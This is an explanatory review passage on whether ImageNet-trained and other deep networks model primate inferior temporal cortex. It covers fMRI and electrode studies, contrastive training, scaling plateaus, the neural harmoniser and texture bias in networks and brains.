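The ImageNet networks matched IT's representational similarity to within the noise only after a readout had reshaped their responses to fit IT. Without the readout, all the networks fell measurably short, and Cadieu and colleagues concluded that a gap remained.

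### Depth in the network and stage in the cortex

The V4 result had suggested that the order of a network's layers might match the order of areas in the ventral stream. Two studies tested this in people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates neural activity from changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared 37 model representations with human IT and with recordings from monkey IT. The representations included HMAX, standard computer vision tools and the layers of an AlexNet trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. The stimuli were 96 colour pictures of isolated objects, too few to fit a readout, so they used representational similarity. They estimated that a perfect model would correlate with human IT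 at between 0.26 and 0.48.

None of the older models came near this range, and a combination of 27 of them reached only 0.17. In AlexNet the correlation rose from 0.03 in the first layer to 0.24 in the seventh, then fell to 0.13 in the eighth, which holds a score for each of the 1,000 categories. The correlation with monkey IT followed the same pattern, rising from 0.08 to 0.29 and then falling to 0.18. This fits the earlier finding about the imaginary model with perfect labels, since IT resembles the representation a network builds to name objects more than it resembles the names themselves.

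The older models failed mainly in how they grouped pictures by category. IT responds similarly to human and animal faces, which look quite unlike each other, and it separates living things from everything else. Models that had never had category labels reproduced neither pattern. AlexNet matched IT's categories better, but not fully. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte therefore used 884 other pictures to train three classifiers on AlexNet's seventh layer, for living things, faces and bodies. They then weighted these classifiers and AlexNet's eight layers to best match human IT, testing the result on pictures left out of the fit. The combination reached 0.38 for human IT, inside the estimated ceiling. It reached 0.40 for monkey IT, although no monkey data had influenced the weights, which suggests that the fit captured something common to both species.

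They concluded that modelling IT may require extensive training with labels. The evidence was weaker than the paper's title implies. AlexNet was the only deep network in the comparison and the only model trained on more than 884 pictures, so its advantage could have come from labels, depth or the amount of training. Extensive training with labels brought no advantage in early visual cortex, where AlexNet's best layer scored 0.17 and a middle stage of HMAX scored 0.22.

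Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, tested more directly whether voxels further along the ventral stream correspond to deeper network layers. They used an eight-layer network trained on ImageNet and existing scans of a person who had viewed 1,870 grey-scale natural photographs. For each voxel, they fitted one readout from each layer on 1,750 of the photographs, then assigned the voxel to the layer that predicted it best in cross-validation.

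The network layer that best predicted a voxel's responses was, on average, 1.8 in V1, 2.3 in V2, 3.0 in V4 and about 5 in the lateral occipital complex, an object-selective region in the human counterpart of IT. A second person, added in 2015, had averages of 1.6, 2.1, 3.9 and 5.2, but the difference between V4 and the lateral occipital complex was not significant. Nine other ImageNet-trained networks of varying design preserved this ordering of areas. Nine networks with the original design but random weights predicted every area worse and did not show the ordering.

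The fits were modest. Only 13% of the voxels scanned in the first person were predictable enough to analyse. Among these, the correlation between predicted and measured responses fell from 0.51 in V1 to 0.30 in V4 and the lateral occipital complex, partly because some voxels have noisier signals. Using the voxels together, though, Güçlü and van Gerven could usually identify which of 1,870 photographs a person had seen. They compared the measured activity with the activity predicted for each photograph and chose correctly 98% of the time for the first person and 93% for the second, where chance would be about one in 1,870.

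Other researchers found a similar ordering using representational similarity. In *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, the deeper layers of an object-trained network corresponded to more anterior regions in both the ventral and dorsal streams. The dorsal stream evidently carries some information that is useful for recognising objects, but this result doesn't explain how it handles motion.

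The match between the order of brain regions and the order of network layers is less secure than it looked. *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* describes an experiment that used brain activity to predict the activity of units in a network called VGG-16, the reverse of the usual direction. The experimenters replaced one layer's activity with values computed from a person's brain scan, then used the remaining layers to identify the object. If V1 corresponds to an early layer, its activity should be most useful when inserted early. Yet activity from every region, including V1, gave the best results in the later layers. This experiment tested whether brain activity can replace a layer's activity, whereas the earlier studies looked for variation that brain and network share. An early layer may also need fine detail that fMRI cannot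 measure.

### Agreement and disagreement in behaviour

A model of the ventral stream should make the same mistakes as primates. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, collected the data that Brain-Score later used for its behavioural test. They used 100 synthetic images of each of 24 objects, which gave 276 possible pairs of objects to tell apart. They tested 1,472 people online and five macaques on tablets in their home cages, where the monkeys got juice for a right answer and a short wait for a wrong one. People and monkeys together completed more than a million trials. For each network, the experimenters trained a classifier on the second-to-last layer and tested it on the same choices.

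When results were averaged over all the pictures of each object, people, monkeys and ImageNet-trained networks found the same pairs of objects hard to tell apart. This agreement is limited support for the networks as models of vision, because almost any system that relies on shape will confuse some of the same objects, and averaging hides which pictures were hard.

The experimenters then compared difficulty picture by picture, on 240 pictures each shown to people about 1,400 times, after subtracting each object's average difficulty. Every network they tested differed significantly from both people and monkeys. A view of a dog that people found hard might be easy for a network, and vice versa. Noise in the human data does not explain the difference, because a separate group of five people largely reproduced the human pattern. The experimenters could not explain it by the object's size, contrast,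 position or angle either, and modifying one of the networks in several simple ways did not remove it.

Other primates come much closer to human behavior. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* reports that the difficulty of individual pictures correlates at 0.77 between macaques and people, and at 0.73 between marmosets, which are much smaller monkeys, and people. Both species tend to find the same pictures hard as people do, without a human brain or human schooling.

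Monkeys and people may not set the same standard for models to match in every task. *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a commentary on a large study by Zhang and colleagues, reports that monkeys' behaviour across many sorting tasks most resembled that of networks trained on images alone. People's behaviour was closer to that of networks trained to link images with language. This matters for the founding studies because they recorded mostly from monkey neurons but took most of their behavioural data from people.

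### Using a network to control neurons

All the evidence so far comes from showing a fixed set of pictures and measuring how well a network's responses track the brain's. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo instead used a network to design new pictures that should have a particular effect on V4, and then showed them to monkeys.

*How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the recordings, describes the set-up. Three macaques first saw 640 grey-scale pictures of objects on natural backgrounds while electrodes recorded from V4. From these responses the experimenters built a model of each site, using the internal units of AlexNet. They then ran an optimisation on the pixels of a picture, in much the same way as training adjusts weights. Writing f(x) for the model's predicted response to a picture x, the procedure repeatedly nudges x in the direction that raises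 f(x):

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x,

where η is again the size of the step. The weights stay fixed and only the picture changes. The result is usually an abstract pattern with no recognisable object in it. In one version the goal was to drive a single site as hard as possible, which the experimenters called "stretch". In another it was to drive one site while keeping its neighbours quiet.

The stretch pictures drove V4 sites to higher firing rates than any of the naturalistic pictures had. Control of one site among many was less complete, but it partly worked even for sites that responded to overlapping parts of the visual field.

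This is a harder test than prediction because optimisation in effect searches for the pictures on which the model's mistakes will be largest. Suppose a V4 site responds to curved edges, and in the test pictures curved edges usually come with a certain texture. A model that responds to the texture will predict the site well on any new picture of the same kind. But optimisation adds as much as it can of whatever the model responds to, so it produces a picture full of texture with no curves, and the site does not respond. The readout must also extrapolate, since the target is higher than every response used to fit it.

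*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review, presents experiments that change V4's activity through the choice of picture as a step from correlational to causal evidence. They show that an experimenter can produce a chosen change in V4's activity this way. But they do not intervene inside the brain, so they cannot show that V4 computes its response by the same steps as AlexNet. Any model that had learned the same relation between pictures and firing rates would produce the same result.

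A related method works in people. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* describes pairing a model of a person's fMRI responses with a network that generates realistic pictures. The method picks the object categories that the model predicts will have the desired effect on a brain region, then refines the pictures within those categories. Using only realistic pictures makes the results easier to interpret but gives the model fewer chances to fail.

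### Why the case was persuasive

Object recognition was an unusually good starting point because people do it almost without effort, experimenters can score it, and there was already evidence that IT supports it. The 2014 experiments confirmed this on their own images, where a simple classifier using IT responses did as well as people and one using V4 responses did not. Any serious model of IT therefore had to be able to recognize objects.

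Earlier models of the ventral stream had fixed filters or learned from thousands of labelled images at most, while AlexNet learned from more than a million in ImageNet. The first result, from HMO, did not require that many images, but the networks that overtook HMO within months relied on them.

The recordings were also large for their time. Cadieu and colleagues used 1,960 pictures, compared with 96 and 150 in two influential earlier studies, and repeated each one 47 times, which kept the noise low enough to show differences between models. The variety of the pictures helped as much as the number, because when objects stay in one position at one size, even a simple model of V1 does fairly well, leaving the networks little room to do better.

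Finally, the earlier models were weak. The leading hand-built model predicted IT no better than a model of V2 did. Doubling the best previous score was a large advance, but it still left half the explainable variance unaccounted for. HMO also differed from HMAX in several ways at once, including its depth, its mixture of differently tuned parts and the automatic search that set its parameters, so it is unclear from the comparison which of these improved its predictions.

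## What produces the match: task, architecture or data

The object-trained networks of 2014 differed from earlier models of inferior temporal cortex (IT) in task, architecture and, in most cases, amount of training data. However, the claim that IT is optimised for object recognition attributes the networks' match with IT to the task alone. Researchers have since varied all three factors, but seldom one at a time.

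### Training without labels

ImageNet training uses 1.2 million labelled photographs. Infants hear far fewer names than that, and monkeys hear none. In 2014, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had no deep network trained without labels to compare with AlexNet. Contrastive learning, a form of self-supervised training, later provided one. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) describes one version of this method.

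1. Take a photograph and make five altered copies by cropping it, rescaling it and shifting its colours.
2. Pass each copy through the network, which turns it into a list of 128 numbers. Rescale the list to length 1, so that every copy becomes a point on the surface of a sphere.
3. Adjust the weights so that the five points move towards their average.
4. At the same time, push them away from the points for the 4,096 most recent images, which the program keeps in a memory.

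A common form of the contrastive loss combines the last two steps:

L = −log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / ( exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σₖ exp(z·zₖ/τ) ) ].

Here z is the point for one copy, z⁺ is the point for another copy of the same photograph (or the average of the copies), and the zₖ are the points for other photographs. The product z·z⁺ is 1 when the two points coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near points from far ones. If τ is 0.1 and all 4,096 other photographs have a product of 0 with z, raising the product of the two copies from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss from about 3.4 to about 0.4. Without the other photographs in the denominator, the network could bring the copies together by sending every photograph to the same point.

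This procedure uses no category labels such as "dog" or "chair". The two copies differ in their exact colours and framing, so the network has to match them by whatever features survive the alterations. Photographs of similar objects tend to share those features and end up close together. Konkle and Alvarez labelled each ImageNet picture according to its nearest neighbours on the sphere and got the right one of 1,000 categories 37% of the time. The same architecture reached 59% after training with labels and 3.5% with no training.

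Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream*, compared unsupervised networks with recordings from macaques. Contrastive networks predicted neural responses in several ventral areas at least as well as the best label-trained networks, and their layers matched the areas in the expected order. The result roughly held when the networks were trained on footage from cameras worn on children's heads, although predictions were weaker.

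Other label-free goals did worse. An earlier short paper, *Self-supervised Neural Network Models of Higher Visual Cortex Development* (Zhuang, Yan and colleagues, 2019), had trained networks to colour grey photographs or to estimate the depth of each point in a scene. These networks predicted V4 well but not IT, whereas networks trained to relate each image to many others predicted both. Labels still improved the match to behaviour. A label-trained network made errors more like those of people and monkeys than the best label-free network did, and adding labels for 3% of ImageNet, about 36,000 pictures, closed part of the gap.

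Konkle and Alvarez also found little difference between the two kinds of training in human brain scans. In the most anterior part of the ventral stream, their networks trained without labels explained on average 32% of the explainable variance for 72 everyday objects, and label-trained networks explained 28%. On an easier set of eight items, each shown at five orientations, they explained 94% and 87%. Newer contrastive networks classified far more accurately but did not account for the remaining variance on the harder set.

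Even face-selective regions do not seem to require a face-specific goal. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) reports that contrastive networks trained on varied images developed units that prefer particular categories, and that features from these networks predicted face-selective regions better than features from a network trained only on faces.

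Contrastive training requires finer distinctions than object naming, since it treats every photograph as different from every other. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks on much coarser distinctions. They found the directions in an already trained network's feature space along which ImageNet pictures varied most, and split the pictures at the median of each. Three splits give eight classes, each with well over 100,000 pictures. They then trained networks from scratch only to sort pictures into these classes. Each label carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 for a choice among 1,000 categories.

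Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched macaque IT and the human ventral stream at least as well as networks trained on 1,000. The coarse labels came from a network that had already learned a good deal about objects, but classes built from hand-chosen distinctions gave similar results. When the same photographs were split into the same number of classes by raw pixel values, the trained networks matched the brain less well than an untrained network.

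### Architecture, and networks that have learned nothing

In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (2021), Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues used representational similarity to compare each of nine convolutional networks with human IT. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 to 138 million weights, and all had learned to name ImageNet objects. The brain data came from 24 people who viewed 62 pictures of faces, objects and places during fMRI.

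Storrs and colleagues tested every network with trained and with random weights, and with and without fitting to IT. To fit a network, they reweighted 100 principal components in each layer to match IT, then tested the result on new people and new pictures. Without training or fitting, the networks explained on average 12% of the explainable variance. Training alone raised this to 19% and fitting alone to 21%. Training and fitting together raised it to 48%, far more than the sum of the separate gains. They conclude that object training gives a network useful features, but not in the proportions that IT uses.

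After training and fitting, the differences between networks were no larger than the differences between individual people, and neither depth nor ImageNet accuracy predicted which network would do best. But the experiment could not have detected small differences, because it used only 62 pictures and noise meant that even a perfect model could explain only about 16% of the raw variance. The result shows that variations on the convolutional design matter little, but leaves open whether the design itself matters.

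Untrained networks isolate the effect of architecture. Even random filters respond to local contrast, and pooling gives some tolerance to position, so a convolutional network crudely resembles early visual cortex before any training. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) reports that an untrained network matched human V1 better than an object-trained one, but matched IT and a parietal region worse. Truzzi and Cusack (2020) argued in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* that architecture contributes more than learned weights to the similarity with IT.

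Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner made the strongest case for architecture in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025). They compared dozens of wide, randomly initialised networks with recordings from monkeys and people. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, convolutional networks matched the recordings almost as well as classic pretrained networks when they shrank the spatial map through pooling and greatly increased the number of feature channels. Widening did much less for other architectures. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites the same work as showing that untrained convolutional networks match visual cortex far better than untrained transformers, a newer design without built-in local filters.

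This result is hard to reconcile with the poor IT scores of untrained networks in other studies. In a later paper, Bonner and Mehta note that random convolutional networks fall far behind trained ones in the higher areas. Width probably explains much of the difference, because a flexible readout gains from the many unrelated features of a very wide random network. Networks of ordinary width, compared without a readout, lack this advantage. If so, the untrained result shows how much of the measured match convolution, width and regression can produce together, and only a trained network's improvement on that is evidence about its task.

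Brain data can also influence a model through the choice of architecture. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search for convolutional designs that match the brain. The search produced networks with random weights that scored above pretrained classifiers. Because the search selected designs for their fit to the brain, the result is weak evidence about what evolution or experience optimised.

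### The pictures a network learns from

It is hard to tell why one network taken from the internet matches the brain better than another, because a newer network usually has a new architecture, a new task and more data. Conwell and colleagues (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us*, compared 72 networks on 16 regions of the human visual system. Large differences in architecture, including the absence of convolution, hardly affected how well the networks predicted responses in these regions. The task mattered more, and categorisation and self-supervised networks predicted the responses best.

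In a larger 2024 study, *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*, Conwell and colleagues compared sets of networks, from a collection of 224, that differed in only one respect, such as a convolutional network and a transformer trained on the same images for the same goal. Architecture made little difference to how well a network matched the brain. Whether a network learned from images alone or from images paired with captions also mattered little. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that the most consistent influence was the variety of a network's "visual diet", the images it trains on.

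Konkle and Alvarez had found that the choice of training images mattered less. They trained their contrastive network on objects, scenes, faces, or a mixture of all three, and most versions predicted brain responses about as well as the version trained on ImageNet. Only the face-trained network did clearly worse, and only on one of the two sets of test pictures. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* likewise reports that networks trained on broad image collections predicted responses in face, body and place regions better than a network of the same design trained only on faces. Training on too narrow a range of images makes these predictions worse. Once the range is reasonably broad, widening it further seems to bring only small gains, which a study needs many networks and a rich set of test pictures to detect.

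How much the architecture matters also depends on the amount of training. With random weights, convolutional networks match biological vision clearly better than transformers do, but after training the two do about equally well. Convolution seems to build in regularities of images that a transformer can learn from enough examples. An animal's visual system may likewise come partly from evolved wiring and partly from experience, and comparing fully trained networks cannot separate the two.

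### Why a good fit does not identify the objective

Two hypotheses about IT can make the argument concrete. Under A, IT is optimised for naming objects. Under B, it is optimised for telling individual views apart. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a good fit on the odds between them:

P(A | fit) / P(B | fit) = [ P(fit | A) / P(fit | B) ] × [ P(A) / P(B) ].

The 2014 result showed that a good fit was likely under A, but it could favour A over B only if the fit was less likely under B. Since contrastive networks predict IT about as well as label-trained ones, the first ratio on the right is close to 1, and the neural data barely change the odds. The same holds for networks trained on eight coarse classes. A model can therefore predict IT extremely well without showing which of these goals, if any, shaped IT.

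A network's poor fit to the brain is evidence against the goal it was trained on. Networks trained to fill in colours, estimate depth or sort pictures by pixel values matched the higher visual areas less well, given broadly similar architectures and images. *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks* compared 18 tasks using an identical encoder, the part of the network that processes the image, so that only the task could produce differences. Tasks about low-level image properties best matched early areas, tasks about three-dimensional structure matched dorsal regions, and tasks about meaning matched ventral ones. Such comparisons can distinguish broad families of goals, even when they cannot identify one goal within a family.

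Some training goals appear to match the brain equally well only because the test can't distinguish between them. Höfling and colleagues scored 47 networks on fMRI responses from ten people watching three-second videos. They counted a network as equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best network's 95% confidence interval. Most regions had several equivalents, and the best-aligned networks overall included one trained to match images with captions and another trained to recover the three-dimensional layout of a scene. With a fitted readout, the best networks predicted a person's responses as well as other people's brains did, so the score could not rank them any further.

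They then applied a stricter test. A region such as V4 in one person resembles some regions of another person's brain more than others, which gives it a characteristic list of similarities. A layer that really corresponds to V4 should produce a similar list when compared with all the regions. These lists were very stable from person to person, but many top-ranked networks failed to reproduce them, and networks with equivalent scores differed sharply on this test. Yang (2024), in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, found something similar by mapping each part of the brain to the layer that best predicts it. Networks with the same architecture but different training goals and data could have similar scores even though their layers mapped onto the brain very differently.

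### A goal behind the goals

Defenders of the optimisation account can reply that the successful objectives are versions of one goal. The mathematics gives this some support. An ordinary classifier minimises

L = −log [ exp(z·w_y) / Σₖ exp(z·wₖ) ],

where z is the network's response to a picture, each wₖ is a learned template for one category, and w_y is the template for the right one. Apart from the constant τ, this is the contrastive loss with category templates in place of other photographs. Contrastive training in effect treats each photograph as a category of its own. Either way, the network must give similar responses to pictures that count as the same and different responses to the rest, which means ignoring changes in framing, size and colour.

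If this is right, the 2014 conclusion needs restating. IT would be optimised for something like a stable description of what is in view, which recognition needs but other behaviour could also use. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* proposes a candidate for this description. In monkeys, the higher ventral areas increasingly separate an object's identity from its pose and background, so that either can change without affecting how the other is represented. This keeps the information about pose, which a network trained only to name objects does not need to preserve.

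Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that networks with different designs, tasks and training data share a set of learned dimensions that account for most of their similarity to the human brain. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions hardly weakened its match to the brain. Perhaps any capable system that processes natural images learns these dimensions, in which case they reflect the images more than any particular task. But the networks trained on pixel-based classes were given the same photographs and still matched the brain poorly, so exposure to natural images isn't sufficient.

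An experiment could separate the two views by keeping the architecture and images fixed and removing the ingredient that the successful goals supposedly share. For instance, a contrastive network could learn from copies of each image that differ in colour but never in position or size. If the shared goal explains the match, the network should predict IT less well, especially for pictures in which position and size vary. If natural images explain it, the match should survive, along with the shared dimensions. Testing on pictures where the trained networks disagree would also help. So would scoring the networks without a fitted readout, because reweighting can restore features that training had made rare.

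Neither outcome would show whether the goal comes from evolution or experience. A monkey that has never been taught a category may still have inherited a visual system that evolved to recognise food and predators, and training a network on labels could be a fair stand-in for that evolution.

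## More accurate networks stopped being better models of IT

For several years, networks that recognised objects better also seemed to predict inferior temporal cortex (IT) better, so that advances in computer vision produced better models of the brain. In the first Brain-Score comparison, ImageNet accuracy and IT prediction correlated at 0.92 across networks, though more weakly among the most accurate ones. Engineers have since built much larger networks and trained them on many more pictures. Some now match or beat people at labelling ImageNet photographs, but their predictions of IT have not improved at the same rate.

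### The reversal

In 2023 Linsley and colleagues compared the ImageNet accuracy of 104 networks on the Brain-Score website with their scores on three sets of IT recordings. On all three, the most accurate networks predicted IT worse than some less accurate networks did.

The monkeys in those experiments had seen grey-scale pictures, some of them computer renderings. A network closely adapted to colour photographs might do badly on such pictures without being a worse model of IT. The group therefore turned to recordings that Michael Arcaro, Carlos Ponce and Margaret Livingstone had made with colour photographs. Two monkeys each saw their own set of 14. The animal fixated a dot while a photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds in a different position each time, so that a neuron's receptive field fell on different parts of the picture. This gave a map of which parts drove each neuron. The recordings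 came from 63 neurons in the first monkey and 32 in the second.

To score a network, Linsley and colleagues cut its feature maps into matching patches, fitted a readout and tested it on a photograph left out of the fit. Their 135 networks included 62 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet, 23 trained on additional pictures, 25 transformers, 10 self-supervised networks and 15 trained to resist noise or deliberately misleading images. Prediction again worsened as accuracy rose in both monkeys, and no type of network was an exception. ConvNeXt-tiny, a small network with 74.3% accuracy, predicted the neurons as well as one with 84.9%.

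Linsley and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with newer networks. On Brain-Score's IT data, prediction improved with accuracy until networks reached about 70% on ImageNet and explained roughly half the neural variance, then got worse as accuracy rose further. People submit networks to Brain-Score under pseudonyms and often without training details, so the group also tested several hundred networks from a public library that documents them. They measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several labels per picture, which five people had spent a year labelling. Of these networks, 111 scored within the human range and four, all from the EVA family, scored above it. Yet EVA-02, released in 2023, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

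The group used the networks' documented training histories to look for what good predictors of IT had in common. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy and more training data tended to predict IT better. Among the more accurate ones, none of the factors the group tested explained the differences in prediction, including the number of layers, the number of weights, the variety of the training data, and whether the network was convolutional or a transformer.

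### Plateau or decline

The trend lines in the 2025 analysis follow only the networks on the Pareto frontier, those for which no other network is both more accurate and better at predicting IT. Past the accuracy of the best IT predictor, the line can therefore only fall, however the other networks are scattered. The two pairs of networks above also show a lack of progress more than a loss, since the newer or more accurate network in each pair did as well as the other.

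Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found a plateau. Instead of taking networks from the internet, they trained more than 600 from scratch under controlled conditions. They varied the size of the network and gave it between one picture per category and the whole of ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories. They then fitted a curve relating the Brain-Score results to the computation spent on training:

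S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16),

where S is the neural score and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, in units of 10¹³. As C grows, the last term shrinks and S approaches 0.48. Each tenfold increase in computation closes about 31% of the remaining distance, so the gains soon become tiny. More data helped more than larger networks did, and the same levelling-off appeared in networks that learned without labels.

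The score for behaviour, which measures whether networks and primates confuse the same objects in the same pictures, followed a different curve, S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06). This curve tends towards a perfect score, but halving the remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much computation, far beyond the range of the experiment.

A formula of this shape can only rise towards its limit, so the fitted curve could not have shown a decline. The networks also lacked the enormous training sets used for the most accurate recent models. A sequel, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), partly fills that gap and extends the analysis to eight sets of recordings, from electrodes in macaques to brain scans and scalp recordings in people. Curves fitted without the large pretrained networks still predicted how those networks would score,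 and the curves levelled off for every kind of recording. Among networks trained with labels, more accurate ones had higher average scores, but the gains were smaller at the highest accuracies.

A different measure, however, shows a decline across all the networks tested, not only the most accurate ones. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) asked whether a network's responses and a monkey's neural responses favor the same decision about the same picture. Their method has three steps.

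1. Take two categories, such as cars and chairs, and find the weighted sum of the neurons' responses that best separates them.
2. Do the same for the units in the network's second-to-last layer.
3. Each picture now has two numbers, showing how car-like it is to the neurons and how car-like to the network. Correlate these numbers within each category, correct for noise, and average over all pairs of categories.

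Because the correlation is computed within each category, a network cannot score well merely by telling cars from chairs. It scores well only if the cars it represents as most chair-like also look chair-like to the monkey. The method fits no readout from network to neurons, so a flexible readout cannot make up for a poor network.

Agreement between the V4 and IT neurons of two monkeys was 0.57. Agreement with the monkeys averaged 0.29 across 43 networks trained on ImageNet, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to agree less (r = −0.70). Thirteen networks trained on larger collections averaged 0.24. Training networks to resist misleading images made them agree closely with one another, at 0.69, but not with the monkeys.

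The second-to-last layer may not be the one that most resembles IT, and it could become less similar as networks grow deeper even if an earlier layer stays close. The recordings are also among those Brain-Score uses, so the result adds a new method but no data from new animals. Together, the studies make it safe to say that more accurate networks no longer predict IT better, but whether they predict it worse depends on the networks and the measure.

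### A difference in features

Linsley and colleagues propose that recent networks reach their high accuracy by using features that primates do not. A photograph of a fish may contain a fisherman's hands, a boat and a watermark, all of which help predict the label. A large network trained on millions of examples can learn such cues, but a monkey has little reason to.

To find out which features people use, the group built an online game called ClickMe. Players marked the parts of a photograph that would help a computer "student" recognise the object. Different players marked similar parts, and these parts helped people recognise the objects more than parts that merely catch the eye did. The group correlated the map of players' marks for each photograph with a map of how much the network's decision would change if each pixel changed slightly. The correlation shows whether people and the network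 rely on the same parts.

A network trained to resist misleading images matched the human maps best, capturing about half of their variance. As networks became more accurate, they matched people less and less well. Some relied on background textures or on labels printed in the picture.

The spatial maps from IT gave similar results. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces, but the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background instead.

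These results are compatible with Gokce and Schrimpf's finding that behaviour becomes more human-like with scale. Their test measures which pictures are hard for a system, while the ClickMe maps show which parts of a picture it relies on. Two systems may well have trouble with the same pictures for different reasons.

### The neural harmoniser

In these comparisons, as accuracy rose, the match to human maps fell and predictions of IT got worse. To test whether the features caused the poor predictions, Linsley and colleagues changed the features and measured the predictions again.

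The neural harmoniser is a training method that adds a second penalty to the usual one for wrong labels. For each training photograph with a human ClickMe map, the program computes the network's own map of important pixels. It rescales both maps to the same average and spread, sets everything below average to zero, and compares them at several levels of blur, from fine detail to rough layout. The second penalty grows with the difference between the maps, so the network has to learn the right label while relying on roughly the same parts of the image as people do. About 200,000 ImageNet photographs had human maps, and the rest contributed only the ordinary penalty. The training used no neural data.

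The group trained six networks of different designs this way. On average, they predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than the best ordinary network, in both face-selective regions of the first monkey and in the one region recorded in the second. The improvement required no special architecture, which suggests that the usual training does more harm than the usual designs. In a further analysis of two versions of the same network, the harmonised version's predictions relied mainly on parts of faces, arms and heads, while the ordinary version's relied on backgrounds, edges and a mixture of body parts.

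The harmonised networks still explained only 50 to 60% of the variance, and part of their advantage may come from where the electrodes were placed. The electrodes sat in patches of IT that prefer faces, and players asked to mark what identifies a dog or a person may well mark the head. A network that learns from the players' maps would then predict face-selective neurons better without becoming a better model of IT as a whole. Repeating the comparison on neurons that prefer other objects would test this.

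Another possible remedy is to train networks directly on brain recordings. Gokce and colleagues continued training already trained networks on a mixture of ImageNet pictures and neural responses. With a small transformer, the average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The gains were small, but they usually carried over to other sets of recordings, which is evidence against simple overfitting. The convolutional networks gained little or nothing.

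### Texture and shape

The best-known difference between networks and people is that networks rely more on texture to recognize objects. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly identified the cat, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified the picture as an elephant. Some newer networks classify by shape almost as often as people do, but they are still only weakly sensitive to how an object's parts fit together. If IT stores the shapes of objects, a bias toward texture would be an obvious reason for networks to predict it badly.

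A texture, in this literature, is a set of local features whose exact arrangement doesn't matter. Bark is still bark if the cracks move. A common way to capture this uses the feature maps of a network:

G_ij = Σ_m F_im F_jm,

where F_im is the response of feature i at position m. The sum runs over all positions, so G records which features occur together but not where. Shuffling the positions would leave it unchanged. A program can start from random pixels and adjust them until G matches that of a photograph. The result has the photograph's fur, bark or feathers but no recognisable animal or tree.

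Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner used pictures of this kind in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (2022). People easily picked out a real object among scrambled pictures with similar features. Models built from fMRI responses in the object-selective regions of their brains could not, and neither could networks trained on ImageNet. However, a readout fitted to particular images did recover some information about arrangement from the brain responses. The higher visual areas may therefore supply texture-like features that later stages combine into objects.

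Recordings from monkeys support this. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports a 2024 experiment that varied the shape, texture and pose of new objects independently and found a texture bias in IT. *Neuronal Tuning Aligns Dynamically with Object- and Texture Manifolds* used each neuron's responses to steer two image generators, one emphasising texture and the other objects, towards pictures the neuron preferred. Neurons in V1 and V4 favoured the texture generator. Many neurons in posterior IT responded equally well to both kinds of picture, apparently because both contained the same local patterns. A preference for object-like pictures appeared later in the neurons' response.

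If IT is itself texture-like, the networks' texture bias cannot be the whole reason they predict IT poorly, and may even explain why they predict it as well as they do. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) argues that networks and the human visual system resemble each other in their texture-like representations but not in how they treat overall shape. One experiment tested this kind of claim with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. A network's responses to scrambled photographs predicted the human brain waves evoked by the originals as well as its responses to the originals did.

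If networks and brains mainly share local features, and networks learn those features fairly early, then further gains in accuracy need not improve the match, which would fit the plateau. This would also explain why a preference for texture and a reliance on backgrounds are different problems. A network that identifies a leopard by its spots uses texture on the object, which IT neurons may also respond to, while a network that identifies it by the grass behind it uses features outside the object.

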